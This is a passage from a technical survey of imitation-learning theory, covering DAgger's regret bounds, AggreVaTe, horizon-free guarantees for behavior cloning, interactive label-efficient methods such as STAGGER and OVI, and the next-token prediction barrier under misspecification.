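A lemma bounds the difference. The expert stays out of an entire run of $T$ steps with probability $(1-\beta_i)^T$, and such a run is indistinguishable from one by the learner alone. If $d'$ is the state distribution over the runs in which the expert acts at least once, then

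$$d_{\pi_i}=(1-\beta_i)^T d_{\hat\pi_i}+\big(1-(1-\beta_i)^T\big)\,d'.$$

The absolute differences between two distributions, summed over all states, are at most 2. Since $(1-\beta_i)^T\ge1-T\beta_i$, the sum for $d_{\pi_i}$ and $d_{\hat\pi_i}$ is at most $2\min(1,T\beta_i)$. If the loss lies between 0 and $\ell_{\max}$, its averages under these two distributions differ by at most $2\ell_{\max}\min(1,T\beta_i)$.

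Write $e_i$ for the loss of $\hat\pi_i$ on its own states. The best policy in the sequence is at least as good as the average one, so

$$\min_i e_i\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e_i\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)+\frac{2\ell_{\max}}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\min(1,T\beta_i).$$

The first sum on the right is the average loss of an online learner, which by the definition of regret equals $\gamma_N$ plus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. Call the latter $\epsilon_N=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_i\mathbb E_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$. If $\beta_i$ never increases and $n_\beta$ is the last round in which it exceeds $1/T$, the result is

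$$\min_i e_i\le\epsilon_N+\gamma_N+\frac{2\ell_{\max}}{N}\Big[n_\beta+T\sum_{i=n_\beta+1}^N\beta_i\Big].$$

The last term is the penalty for letting the expert help. With $T=100$, losses up to 1, and an expert share $\beta_i$ that starts at 1 and halves each round, $n_\beta=7$, because the share is 1/64 in round 7, still above 1/100, and 1/128 in round 8. The later shares add up to at most 1/64, which contributes $100/64\approx1.56$. The penalty is therefore $2\times8.56/N$, or about $17/N$. After 20 rounds it is 0.86, which makes the bound almost uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. It falls below 0.01 after about 1,700 rounds.

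If the expert's share in round $i$ is $0.9^{i-1}$, the penalty rises to about $107/N$. If the expert acts only in the first round, it is $2/N$. These are worst-case figures, and a tighter lemma in the appendix of a later paper by Ross and Bagnell would halve them all. Still, the expert's help loosens the bound even where it makes the early data more useful.

By the $uTe$ theorem, the best policy in the sequence has a performance gap of at most $uT$ times the right-hand side of the no-regret bound. Both $\gamma_N$ and the penalty fall roughly as $1/N$, so the gap is at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant if the number of rounds grows in proportion to $uT$, up to logarithmic factors. SMILe's guarantee requires on the order of $T^2\log T$ rounds, and SEARN's requires on the order of $T^3\log T$.

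### How many runs the guarantee needs

So far each round has supplied the exact average over all the states that $\pi_i$ might visit. In practice it supplies $m$ runs. These runs are not independent of each other, because the policy in one round depends on the data from earlier rounds. But once a policy is fixed, its average loss over a new run is equally likely to err on either side in the sense that the expected error is zero. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality covers sequences of this kind. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it adds only

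$$\ell_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{mN}}$$

to the bound, and it allows $\epsilon_N$ to be replaced by $\hat\epsilon_N$, the training loss of the best policy on the collected data. That is useful, because an engineer can measure $\hat\epsilon_N$.

For $T=100$, losses up to 1 and 95% confidence, keeping the added term below $1/T$ takes about 60,000 runs, or 6 million labels. Keeping its effect on the performance gap below 1 multiplies this by $u^2$, so a task with $u=5$ would need 1.5 million runs. Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis using strong convexity could reduce the growth in the number of runs from $T^2$ to about $T\log T$. Their game experiments went well with 20 rounds, so the theorem gives little indication of how much data DAgger needs on a particular task.

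All of these labels have to come from an interactive expert. Kakade and Sun's *Interactive Imitation Learning* assumes that the learner can query this expert at any time and in any state during training. They note that this is expensive, especially when the expert is a person, but that the expert can also be a program. In their off-road driving example, a planner with expensive sensors and plenty of computing power provides the labels for a network that will drive using only cheap sensors.

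### When the loss is a count of mistakes

The regret bound for Follow-The-Leader requires a strongly convex loss, but the natural loss for discrete actions is the number of disagreements with the expert, which is not continuous in the parameters of most policies. Any other no-regret algorithm could replace Follow-The-Leader, but Li and Zhang proved that there may be none. They showed that for every horizon of three steps or more, there is a task, an expert and a class of policies for which every learner that plays policies from the class has average regret above a fixed positive amount, however many rounds it plays.

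A driving task with two commands shows how this can happen. The policy class contains two policies, "always left" and "always right". The expert steers left at the start and after that steers back from whichever side the car is on. If the learner plays "always left", the car stays on the left, where "always right" would have agreed with the expert at every step but the first. If the learner plays "always right", "always left" would have agreed at every step. Over 100 steps, no way of alternating between the two gets the average regret below 0.49.

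In ordinary online learning, choosing at random between policies protects the learner because the adversary must fix the loss before the draw. In imitation learning, the drawn policy generates the states, so the loss can depend on the draw and this protection is lost. Li and Zhang therefore let the learner mix its policies afresh in each state. This makes the loss linear in the mixing weights, so the learner can use no-regret algorithms for linear losses. However, the resulting policy is random, and this kind of randomness made SMILe's controller unsteady.

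Most users of DAgger instead replace the count of mistakes with a convex upper bound, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines. If this loss has enough curvature, Follow-The-Leader has low regret and the $uTe$ theorem still applies. But $\epsilon_N$ now measures the convex loss, and when the policy class does not contain the expert's policy, the policy that minimises this loss can be very different from the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

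### The last policy can be the worst

The theorem guarantees that at least one policy in the sequence is good, but not necessarily the last. People often return the last policy, which has trained on the most data, and get good results, but Cheng and Boots built an example in which it performs poorly.

The task has two steps. The state starts at 0, and the first action $a_1$ moves it to $s_2=\theta a_1$, where $\theta$ is a fixed number. The only cost is $(s_2-a_2)^2$, and the expert's action always equals the current state. The learner must use the same number $x$ for both actions, so its cost is $(\theta-1)^2x^2$. The best choice, $x=0$, has zero cost.

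Suppose $\theta=10$ and the learner starts at $x_1=1$. The state at step two is 10, so the expert's label there is 10, and the learner moves to $x_2=10$. That takes the state to 100. The mean of the two labels is 55, and the next value is 220. In general,

$$x_{n+1}=x_n\Big(1+\frac{\theta-1}{n}\Big)\qquad\text{for } n\ge2,$$

so the sequence grows without limit when $\theta$ exceeds 1 and shrinks to zero when $\theta$ is below 1. With $\theta=10$, the first policy costs 81 and the fourth about 3.9 million. Plain DAgger would also count the disagreement at step one, which slows the growth to 1, 5, 15, 35 but does not stop it. A learner that started at exactly zero would stay there, though any rounding error would set off the same growth.

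The labels in this example are correct, and the loss is strongly convex. The sequence diverges because each change in the policy shifts the states by more than the policy changed. The costs are unbounded, which the no-regret theorem excludes. But Cheng and Boots note that performance can get worse between rounds even when the error term is bounded. They prove that the last policy converges if the state distribution is not too sensitive to changes in the policy, and that regularisation, an added penalty on the parameters, can restore stability when it is too sensitive.

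Returning the best policy avoids the problem, but identifying it requires running each candidate and collecting expert labels in the states it visits. If the only data for this comparison are the $m$ samples from each round, the choice adds an error of order $1/m$ that more rounds do not remove. Picking a policy from the sequence at random needs no validation, and the theorem covers its expected loss because the proof bounds the average loss over the sequence.

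### When no policy fits every state

In the two guarantees, behavior cloning's $\epsilon$ is the error on the expert's states only, while DAgger's $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy in the class on all states visited in training, including unusual ones reached by the early policies. If the class contains the expert's policy, that policy makes both terms zero. A class without it may have to give up accuracy on common states to do better on unusual ones, such as in driving, where it may do worse in the middle of the lane to do better at the road's edge. $\epsilon_N$ can then be well above the cloning error.

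DAgger's bound, $uT\epsilon_N$, is lower than the behavior cloning bound, $T^2\epsilon$, as long as $\epsilon_N$ is less than $T/u$ times the cloning error $\epsilon$. With $T=100$, $u=5$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, $\epsilon_N$ must be below 0.02. In the two-step example above, $\epsilon_N$ can be arbitrarily large, even though the policy class contains one with zero cost.

If one mistake can ruin the whole run, $u$ is close to $T$ and the limit shrinks to the cloning error. Kakade and Sun conclude that DAgger's guarantee is then quadratic in the horizon, no better than behavior cloning's. The expert can label the states below the mountain ridge, but those labels don't help a walker who has already fallen. It would help to tell the learner which mistakes it must never make.

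### AggreVaTe: learning what a mistake costs

DAgger counts all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the problem with a road along a cliff. A learner that drives off the edge at the start disagrees with the expert once. After that, steering no longer matters, so the expert would go straight and the learner agrees with it for the rest of the run. The learner can therefore have a very low imitation loss even though it drove off the cliff immediately.

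Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), asks the expert for a cost instead of an action. For each run it picks a random step $t$. The learner acts until then, tries some action $a$ in the current state $s$, and hands control to the expert. The algorithm records the total cost from step $t$ to the end, which is a sample of $Q^*_{T-t+1}(s,a)$, the expert's cost-to-go. As in DAgger, each round retrains the learner on all the data collected so far. One way to train is to fit a function that predicts each action's cost-to-go, then choose the action with the lowest prediction. If the expert cannot avoid a crash after a certain action, the recorded cost is high, and the learner learns that the action is dangerous.

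The guarantee follows from the same step-by-step swap. Before $u$ entered that proof, there was an exact expression for the performance gap, a sum of differences in the expert's cost-to-go. DAgger replaces each difference with its upper limit, $u$, whenever the actions disagree. AggreVaTe minimises the differences themselves, and as the number of rounds grows its gap is at most

$$T(\epsilon_{\text{class}}+\gamma_N),$$

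where $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average extra cost-to-go of the best policy in the class on the visited states. The factor $u$ is gone because the loss already includes the cost of each mistake. On the ridge, $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is still large if every policy in the class sometimes falls. Cheng and Boots measure the extra cost relative to the expert's own action, and by that measure $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ can be negative. AggreVaTe can then outperform its expert, whereas the best that DAgger's imitation loss can reward is a perfect copy. They also show that DAgger is the special case in which the cost of an action is its distance from the expert's.

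This information is harder to collect. DAgger gets 100 labelled states from a run of 100 steps, while AggreVaTe gets one state, one action and one noisy cost. AggreVaTe also requires a way to measure the task's cost and an expert who can take over in whatever situation the learner has created, which can be dangerous in a real car near a cliff. Ross and Bagnell suggest using DAgger to get a reasonable policy and then AggreVaTe to refine it.

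An expert that is too good can also mislead the learner. Suppose a short road to the goal runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. The expert can drive the short road safely, so its cost-to-go from the start of that road is low. AggreVaTe may send the learner that way even if no policy in the class can drive it without falling, because it records the cost of the expert driving the rest of the way. To avoid this, Ross and Bagnell offer a variant that reverses the roles, so that the expert chooses the states and the learner finishes the run. The costs are then the learner's own, but the guarantee is useful only if the expert's states are close to those of some good policy in the class.

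Many of these objections are much weaker when the task is to label a sentence. The training data includes the correct output, so a program can often compute the expert's cost-to-go for every action without running a policy. Daumé and colleagues had already used this shortcut in SEARN, instead of having the current policy complete each output, and found that it worked about as well on easy problems. AggreVaTe's theorem later justified the shortcut.

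## Newer theory: when plain imitation needs no interaction

DAgger's bound of $uT\epsilon_N$ looks better than behavior cloning's $T^2\epsilon$ when mistakes are easy to recover from. But the bounds use different error rates, so comparing them does not show which method needs more data. In 2024 Foster and colleagues studied how large the performance gap is after $n$ recorded runs of the expert. They found that behavior cloning can need far fewer runs than the factor of $T^2$ suggests, provided that the policy class contains the expert's policy and the learner does not have to learn a separate policy for each step. Under the same conditions, querying the expert interactively does not improve on this in general.

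### Counting whole runs

Syed and Schapire's short proof of the $T^2\epsilon$ bound added up the error rates at the $T$ steps to put an upper limit on the chance that the learner would disagree with the expert at least once during a run. The newer analysis estimates that chance directly.

Let $\rho$ be the chance of a bad run. Suppose that every policy in the class is deterministic, that one of them is the expert's, and that training returns a policy that matches all $n$ recorded runs. A policy with a given $\rho$ matches $n$ independent runs with probability $(1-\rho)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\rho n}$. If $\rho$ exceeds $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, this is less than $\delta/|\Pi|$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. Adding up over all the policies, the chance that any policy this bad matches the recordings is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

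$$\rho\le\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound on $\rho$ does not depend on the horizon because each training example is a whole run. With a million policies, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 runs, $\rho$ is at most 0.017, whether each run has 10 steps or 10,000.

Let the total cost of any run lie between 0 and $R$. The learner loses nothing on good runs and at most $R$ on bad ones, so the performance gap is at most $R\rho$.

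This controls the learner's performance in its own states, although all the data come from the expert's. As in the proof of Ross and Bagnell's theorem, the two pass through the same states until they first disagree. The learner's run therefore contains a disagreement if and only if the expert's does, so $\rho$, the chance of at least one disagreement in a run, is the same for both. The average error per step can differ. In the three-state example with 100 steps, it was 0.001 on the expert's states and 0.1 on the learner's own, while $\rho$ is 0.1 on both.

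### From log loss to a bound on cost

Neural networks usually output probabilities, and training rarely matches every recorded action. In practice, behavior cloning therefore often minimises log loss. Foster and colleagues analysed this version using the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let $P_\pi(o)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ produces the run $o$, meaning the full sequence of states and actions. The squared distance between the learner's runs and the expert's is

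$$D^2=\sum_o\Big(\sqrt{P_{\hat\pi}(o)}-\sqrt{P_{\pi^*}(o)}\Big)^2 .$$

It is 0 if the two policies produce every run with the same probability, and 2 if they never produce the same run.

The probability of a run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the world's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities don't depend on the policy, so the policy with the lowest total log loss is also the one that gives the recorded runs the highest probability. A policy far from the expert's could come out ahead only by luck. For a single run by the expert, the expected value of $\sqrt{P_\pi(o)/P_{\pi^*}(o)}$ is

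$$\sum_o\sqrt{P_\pi(o)\,P_{\pi^*}(o)}=1-\tfrac12D^2,$$

where $D^2$ is now the squared distance between $\pi$ and the expert. For $n$ independent runs, the expected product of these ratios is $(1-\tfrac12D^2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. If $\pi$ has a log loss as low as the expert's, the product is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality the chance of this is no larger than the expected product. The same addition over the class then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy that training returns satisfies

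$$D^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

If the expert is deterministic, this also limits the cost. Runs in which the learner disagrees with the expert at least once have probability $\rho$ when the learner acts and 0 when the expert does. These runs alone contribute $\rho$ to $D^2$, so $\rho\le D^2$ and the gap is at most $RD^2$. The published theorem has looser constants:

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

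A task with a single pass-or-fail result at the end can be modeled with $R=1$. With a million policies, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 runs, the logarithm is 17.5 and the bound is 0.14 at any horizon. If instead every step can add a loss of 1, then $R=T$ and the bound is $0.14T$, which grows linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically. It is 14 for a run of 100 steps and 140 for a run of 1,000.

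If imperfect training leaves the learner's total log loss per run $\eta$ above the lowest in the class, the bound rises by an amount of order $R\eta$. With 0-1 loss, an excess error of $\eta$ per step can add as much as $RT\eta$. Much of this difference, which Foster and colleagues count as an advantage of log loss, comes from the units, because they sum log loss over the run but average 0-1 loss over the steps. For example, an excess log loss of 0.001 per step adds up to 1 over 1,000 steps.

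### Why the older theorem is still true

Ross and Bagnell's theorem bounds the performance gap in terms of the average error per step, $\epsilon$, but the same $\epsilon$ can occur with very different values of $\rho$. If the learner's mistakes on the expert's states are concentrated in a few runs, $\rho$ can be as low as $\epsilon$. If no run contains more than one mistake, $\rho$ is $T\epsilon$, and the gap can reach $T^2\epsilon$.

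Researchers used to derive a data requirement by combining the theorem with a standard result from learning theory, that $n$ runs bring $\epsilon$ down to about $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. Each result is tight for some task, but the combination is not. Since $\rho$ is itself at most $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, $\epsilon$ can be that large only if the mistakes fall in the same few runs, and then the gap is at most about $T\epsilon$. If the mistakes are spread over many runs, $\epsilon$ must be smaller by a factor of up to $T$. For a task of 100 steps that can each cost 1, with a million policies and $\delta=0.05$, the older derivation requires about 168,000 runs to guarantee a gap of at most 1. Counting whole runs reduces this to about 1,700.

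Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behavior cloning solves the three-state example perfectly after a single demonstration. The demonstration shows the correct action in $s_0$, and a learner that takes it never reaches $s_2$. Ross and Bagnell assumed a learner that errs in $s_0$, which is enough to show that their inequality is tight, but not how much data a learner needs.

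### One policy for every step, or one for each

The horizon $T$ can still matter through $|\Pi|$, the number of policies to choose from. That number need not grow with $T$ if the learner shares parameters across steps, either by using one rule throughout the run or by using one network that receives the step number as an input. A label at step 3 then also affects the learner's action at step 50. A transformer that writes text shares parameters this way, because the same weights produce every token.

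Forward Training, by contrast, learns a separate policy for each step. With a million candidate policies at each of 100 steps, the class contains $1{,}000{,}000^{100}$ combinations, and $\log|\Pi|$ is 100 times as large as before. The bound rises from 0.14 to about 11, which is useless when the total cost cannot exceed 1. If every step can cost 1, $R$ contributes another factor of $T$, and the bound again grows quadratically in $T$.

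Rajaraman and colleagues had already studied such policies in their simplest form, a table with a separate entry for each of $S$ states at each step. They proved that the expected gap of behavior cloning with a deterministic expert is at most of order $ST^2/n$, and that no learner can improve on this order for every task. To see roughly why, suppose that each step can bring up any of $S$ rare states, each with probability about $1/n$. After $n$ demonstrations, a constant fraction of the table entries for these states is still blank. A new run hits a blank entry with probability of order $S/n$ at each step, and of order $ST/n$ over the whole run. A wrong guess there can leave the learner up to $T$ behind the expert on that run, so the expected gap can reach order $ST^2/n$.

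Their lower bound also applies to a learner that queries the expert during $n$ runs of its own, so DAgger cannot beat behavior cloning in the worst case. There, a single wrong action can widen the gap to the expert by order $T$, so $u$ is also of order $T$. Interaction helps when $u$ is smaller. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) quotes a later theorem from Rajaraman's group that bounds DAgger's gap for such tables by order $uST/n$. Foster and colleagues extend this to other classes with separate policies for each step. For a deterministic expert, their bound for a log-loss version of DAgger matches the behavior cloning bound with $u$ in place of $R$, up to constants and logarithms.

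A learner that knows how the world responds to actions can also do better than $T^2$ without more help from the expert. The MIMIC-MD algorithm of Rajaraman and colleagues copies the expert in states that the demonstrations cover. In other states, it chooses actions that keep its state distribution close to the one in the demonstrations. For a deterministic expert, its expected gap is at most of order $ST^{3/2}/n$.

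### A limit that interaction cannot beat

With shared parameters, the best guarantee any method can give is a gap that grows linearly in $T$ when each step can have a loss of 1. Foster and colleagues proved that, for every $n$ and $T$, there is a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which the expected gap is at least a constant times $T/n$. This holds even if $u=1$, the learner knows how the world responds to actions, and the expert labels every state in the learner's runs.

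A simple task shows how this can happen. A run starts in a rare state with probability $1/n$ and in a common state otherwise, and it stays in the same state for all $T$ steps. The two candidate experts act alike in the common state but differently in the rare one, and only wrong actions cost anything, 1 each, so $u=1$. The learner has about a 37% chance of never seeing the rare state in $n$ runs, in which case it has to guess. A wrong guess costs $T$ in one run out of $n$, so the expected gap is about

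$$0.37\times\tfrac12\times\frac Tn\approx0.18\,\frac Tn .$$

Querying the expert does not help here, because no action takes the learner to the rare state. The result does not rule out an advantage for DAgger on particular tasks, or when the policy class does not contain the expert's policy.

### Experts that act at random

An expert that chooses at random would disagree even with an exact copy of itself, so $\rho$ is no longer a useful measure. The Hellinger distance still works, because it compares the probabilities of runs. The bound now depends on how much the expert's random choices affect the result:

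$$\sigma^2=\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\Big[\big(Q^*_{T-t+1}(s_t,a_t)-V^*_{T-t+1}(s_t)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $Q^*$ is the expert's cost-to-go, $V^*$ is its average over the actions the expert might take, and the expectation is over the expert's own runs. Apart from constants, the performance gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+R\log n\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a deterministic expert, $\sigma^2=0$, so the square-root term is zero. The term is also zero for Syed and Schapire's expert, who tosses a coin to choose between two equally good actions. In general, $\sigma^2$ can be as large as $R^2$. When the square-root term dominates, halving the gap takes four times as many runs instead of twice as many.

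This slower rate also changes how the number of runs needed for a fixed gap depends on the horizon. If every step can cost 1, $\sigma^2$ can be of order $T^2$, so the number of runs grows quadratically with $T$, even with shared parameters. It grows only linearly if no single action can change the expected total cost by more than a constant independent of $T$.

Small differences in probability are hard to detect. It takes on the order of 10,000 observations to tell an expert who picks an action 50% of the time from one who picks it 51% of the time. Foster and colleagues proved a matching lower bound of order $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$, which again holds for interactive learners.

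Rajaraman and colleagues had found a faster rate for tabular problems, of order $ST^2\log n/n$, even with a stochastic expert. But that rate holds on average over possible training sets, so cases where the learner happens to outperform the expert can offset cases where it does worse. The lower bound shows that no learner can reliably achieve such a rate on a single training set.

### Paying for labels instead of runs

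All of these comparisons count runs, but an expert who labels a whole run has to give $T$ labels, many of which may be redundant. In the task with the rare state, for example, all the labels in a run are the same. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore count labelled states instead.

Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert for its action there, and updates the policy before the next run. For a deterministic expert in a class of $|\Pi|$ policies, its gap after $N$ labels is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

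$$uT\,\frac{\log|\Pi|+2\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

Suppose $T=R=100$ and $u=1$, with a million policies and $\delta=0.05$ as before. After 100,000 labels, the bound is 0.02. Behavior cloning gets 1,000 complete runs from the same number of labels, and by the bound that counts whole runs, its gap is at most 1.7.

An interactive label will usually cost more than a recorded action. If it costs $C$ times as much, STAGGER has the better guarantee as long as $C$ is well below $R/u$, which is 100 in this example. On a pass-or-fail task where a single wrong action can turn success into failure, $R$ and $u$ are both 1 and the advantage disappears. Li and Zhang also leave the learner's own runs out of the cost, although STAGGER needs 100,000 of them here. They show that if the expert labels whole runs, a variant of DAgger can match the guarantee for behavior cloning without any assumption about $u$. This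 removes a disadvantage in DAgger's older bound but does not make its guarantee better than behavior cloning's.

Many projects start with recordings and can collect some labels later. Li and Zhang propose WARM-STAGGER for this case. It discards every policy that contradicts the recordings, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its guarantee is roughly the better of those available from the recordings alone and from the labels alone. However, when the policies share parameters, the term for the recordings can be up to $T$ times worse than the behavior cloning bound.

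The combination can also do much better than either source. Li and Zhang illustrate this with a walker on the edge of a cliff, where a wrong step is fatal. The walker occasionally drifts onto a safe slope, where the right action leads back to the edge and a wrong one leads to a rest area. A walker who doesn't know the way out of the rest area stays there until the run ends.

- Behavior cloning never sees the rest area, because the expert never goes there. It must therefore learn the right action in nearly every state on the slope. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, it still performed poorly after its recordings had covered 80% of the slope.
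- STAGGER starts with no knowledge of the edge, so its early policies keep falling off and it collects labels there slowly.
- WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from recordings. It soon makes a mistake on the slope, ends up in the rest area and asks the expert for the way out, after which mistakes on the slope do little harm.

With $S$ states in total, WARM-STAGGER matches the expert after about $S/T$ recorded runs, up to logarithmic factors, and a constant number of interactive labels. On the same task, behavior cloning can still trail the expert by a gap of order $T$ after a number of runs proportional to $S$, and STAGGER can have a gap of the same order after a number of labels proportional to $TS$.

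### Other gains from interaction

Foster and colleagues give three more examples in which interaction saves an arbitrarily large amount of data, though they admit that the constructions are somewhat contrived. One is a two-step task. The expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, but its second is easy to learn and can make up for a poor first action. A learner with only recordings has to copy the first step well, because it hasn't seen how the expert would respond to a different first action. DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn from only a few runs how to correct it at the second.

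In another two-step task, the learner does well once it knows the cost-to-go of each action, but copying the expert's random choices would take a great deal of data. AggreVaTe solves this task in a few runs. An interactive expert who supplies only actions is not enough, and neither are recordings of the expert annotated with the costs-to-go at the expert's states.

The remaining gain comes from deliberate exploration. Suppose the task with the rare state also has a third state, which the learner can reach at will and in which the two candidate experts act differently. One visit there would show which of them the learner is copying. The expert never goes to this state, so the recordings do not contain it. DAgger doesn't deliberately visit it either, since it runs its current best policy, and its expected gap stays at order $T/n$.

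Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, turned the point about costs-to-go into a general result. An expert may choose between equally good actions based on irrelevant details of an image, and a policy class may have to be enormous to reproduce those choices. The expected cost of each action need not depend on those details. Viano and colleagues therefore assume that the learner has a class of functions containing the expert's cost-to-go, but not that it can represent the expert's policy.

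Their algorithm, OVI, learns from the expert's labels one step at a time, as Forward Training does, but unlike AggreVaTe it never observes a cost. At each step, it repeatedly picks the cost-to-go function in the class that gives the expert's actions the greatest advantage over the learner's, then shifts the learner's probabilities towards actions with a low cost under that function. Once the difference between expert and learner is small under every function in the class, it is also small under the true cost-to-go, because the class contains it. The performance gap is the sum over the steps of the differences under the true cost-to-go, so it is small too.

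Viano and colleagues also proved that recordings are not enough under this assumption. In their counterexample, the task has two steps and the class contains only two cost-to-go functions, yet a learner without interaction needs a number of runs proportional to the number of states. OVI solves these tasks by asking the expert once, in a state the expert never reaches. Even with an interactive expert, knowing only the immediate cost of each action is not enough, because the learner cannot tell which actions lead to states with a low cost-to-go. In the table, "enough" means that the amount of data needed depends on the logarithm of the size of the class, not on the number of states.

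| What the learner's class contains | Recorded runs only | Interactive expert |
|---|---|---|
| The immediate cost of each action | Not enough | Not enough |
| The expert's cost-to-go | Not enough | Enough |
| The expert's policy | Enough | Enough |

With the range of the total cost held fixed, the number of expert questions OVI needs for its guarantee grows with the fifth power of the horizon and the fourth power of the inverse target gap. Halving the gap therefore takes 16 times as many questions. In a variant, OVI+, the number of questions grows with only the third power of the horizon and the second power of the inverse gap, but the number of the learner's own runs still grows at the original rate.

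## Limits of the newer theory: weak models, hidden information and continuous actions

A driver stops at a stop sign, waits three seconds and drives on. Suppose a learner chooses an action once a second from the current camera image alone, and the image stays the same while the car stands still. For every stop, the recordings pair that image with "wait" three times and with "go" once. The policy that fits them best chooses "go" with probability 1/4 each second. It waits exactly three seconds in only $(3/4)^3\cdot\tfrac14\approx11\%$ of stops, and in 25% it does not wait at all. Neither more recordings nor an interactive expert would solve this problem, because the right action depends on how long the car has been waiting, which the image does not show.

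This learner's policy class is misspecified, meaning it does not contain the expert's policy, because the expert uses the history of the run and the learner sees only the latest state. A small language model's policy class can also be misspecified if the model is too weak to reproduce the probabilities of the large model it copies. Foster and colleagues' horizon-free guarantees for behavior cloning assume that the class contains the expert's policy.

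### How much worse than the best available policy

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, asked how close a learner can get to the best policy in a misspecified class. They measured error with $D^2$, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the expert's. Let $e^2$ be the smallest value of $D^2$ that any policy in the class achieves. The approximation factor $C$ is the number in the guarantee

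$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\le C\,e^2+(\text{a term that vanishes as the number of runs grows}).$$

If $C=1$, a learner with enough data does as well as the best policy in its class. If $C$ grows with the horizon $T$, the same weakness in the policy class does more harm on longer tasks. For a deterministic expert and a total cost between 0 and $R$, the performance gap is at most of order $RCe^2$. When every step can cost 1, $R$ is of order $T$, so if $C$ is also of order $T$, the bound is of order $T^2e^2$, again quadratic in the horizon.

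Next-token training is behavior cloning with log loss, where the state is the prefix (the tokens so far). Rohatgi and colleagues built an example with two candidate models in which this training ends with a squared error of order $e^2T$. In a case with 100-token answers, the expert answers one rare prompt, which makes up 0.1% of the data, with a string of b's, and every other prompt with a string of a's. Model 1 is correct except on the rare prompt, where it gives each b a probability of only 1/2. Model 2 is correct except on a second prompt, which makes up 6.9% of the data, where it gets the first token wrong with probability 1/5.

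| | Wrong answers, 100 tokens | Log loss per answer | Wrong answers, 1,000 tokens | Log loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1% | 0.069 | 0.1% | 0.69 |
| Model 2 | 1.4% | 0.015 | 13.9% | 0.15 |

Training picks model 2 because its log loss is lower, even though it gives 14 times as many wrong answers. With 1,000 tokens, training still picks model 2 even when the second prompt makes up 69% of the data, and model 2 is then wrong 139 times as often.

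This happens because log loss keeps adding up after an answer is already certain to be wrong. On the rare prompt, model 1 has a loss of $\log 2\approx0.69$ on each of the 100 tokens, or 69 in total. Model 2 has a loss of only 0.22 on the second prompt. One wrong answer from model 1 therefore adds as much loss as 310 answers from model 2, a fifth of which (62) are wrong.

The effect is stronger if a model can give the correct token a lower probability. If that probability can be as low as $1/W$ times the expert's, $C$ can be of order $T\log W$, and if it can be zero, no finite $C$ exists. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that a learner can keep $C$ within this order by training on several separate parts of the data and then selecting among the results. When the expert's probabilities are available, as they often are when one language model copies another, the learner can mix a tiny share of them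 into its own when computing the loss. This replaces $\log W$ with a logarithm of the horizon and the number of runs, but the factor $T$ remains.

### What unlimited computation would achieve

The recordings contain enough information to avoid the factor $T$. Rohatgi and colleagues showed this with the rho-estimator, a method from statistics that compares candidate models in pairs. Let $r$ be the probability that one model gives to a whole recorded run, divided by the probability that its rival gives to it. Comparing log losses amounts to adding up $-\log r$, which has no upper limit. The rho-estimator adds up

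$$\tau(r)=\frac{1-\sqrt r}{1+\sqrt r}$$

instead, which always lies between $-1$ and 1. It then selects the model whose worst result against any rival is lowest.

In the example with 100 tokens, an answer to the rare prompt now counts about 1 against model 1. An answer to the second prompt counts only 0.056 in model 1's favour, but these answers are 69 times as common, so the rho-estimator correctly selects model 1. In general, the rho-estimator's $C$ does not grow with the horizon. The proof gives a constant of 68, so the guarantee is most useful for long sequences.

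The rho-estimator is impractical for large models. The learner has to search for the best model and, for each candidate, search again for the model that compares most favorably against it. The comparison also puts the probability of a whole run, a product of $T$ factors, inside $\tau$, so it does not split into a separate loss for each token.

### The barrier for losses that add up over steps

Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no method of this simpler kind can match the rho-estimator in general. Their theorem covers any learner that fixes its policy for step 1, then step 2 and so on, using only its own earlier choices and the expert's policy up to the current step. The result holds even if the learner knows the expert's policy at those steps exactly, so it does not depend on a shortage of data. When the policy class has a separate policy for each step, the theorem covers minimising any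 sum of per-step losses.

The proof uses an expert that always writes the same secret string of $T$ random bits. For each step, the learner must choose a policy built around a guess at the entire string. That policy writes the next bit of its guess, but fails if the prompt equals the guess. A learner given the secret string could use it as the guess at every step, and would then fail on one prompt out of $2^T$. A learner that goes step by step has seen only the first $t$ bits at step $t$ and must guess the rest. Half the time, the next bit contradicts its guess, and it needs a new one. It uses about $T/2$ different guesses, each of which adds a prompt on which it fails, so $C$ is of order $T$.

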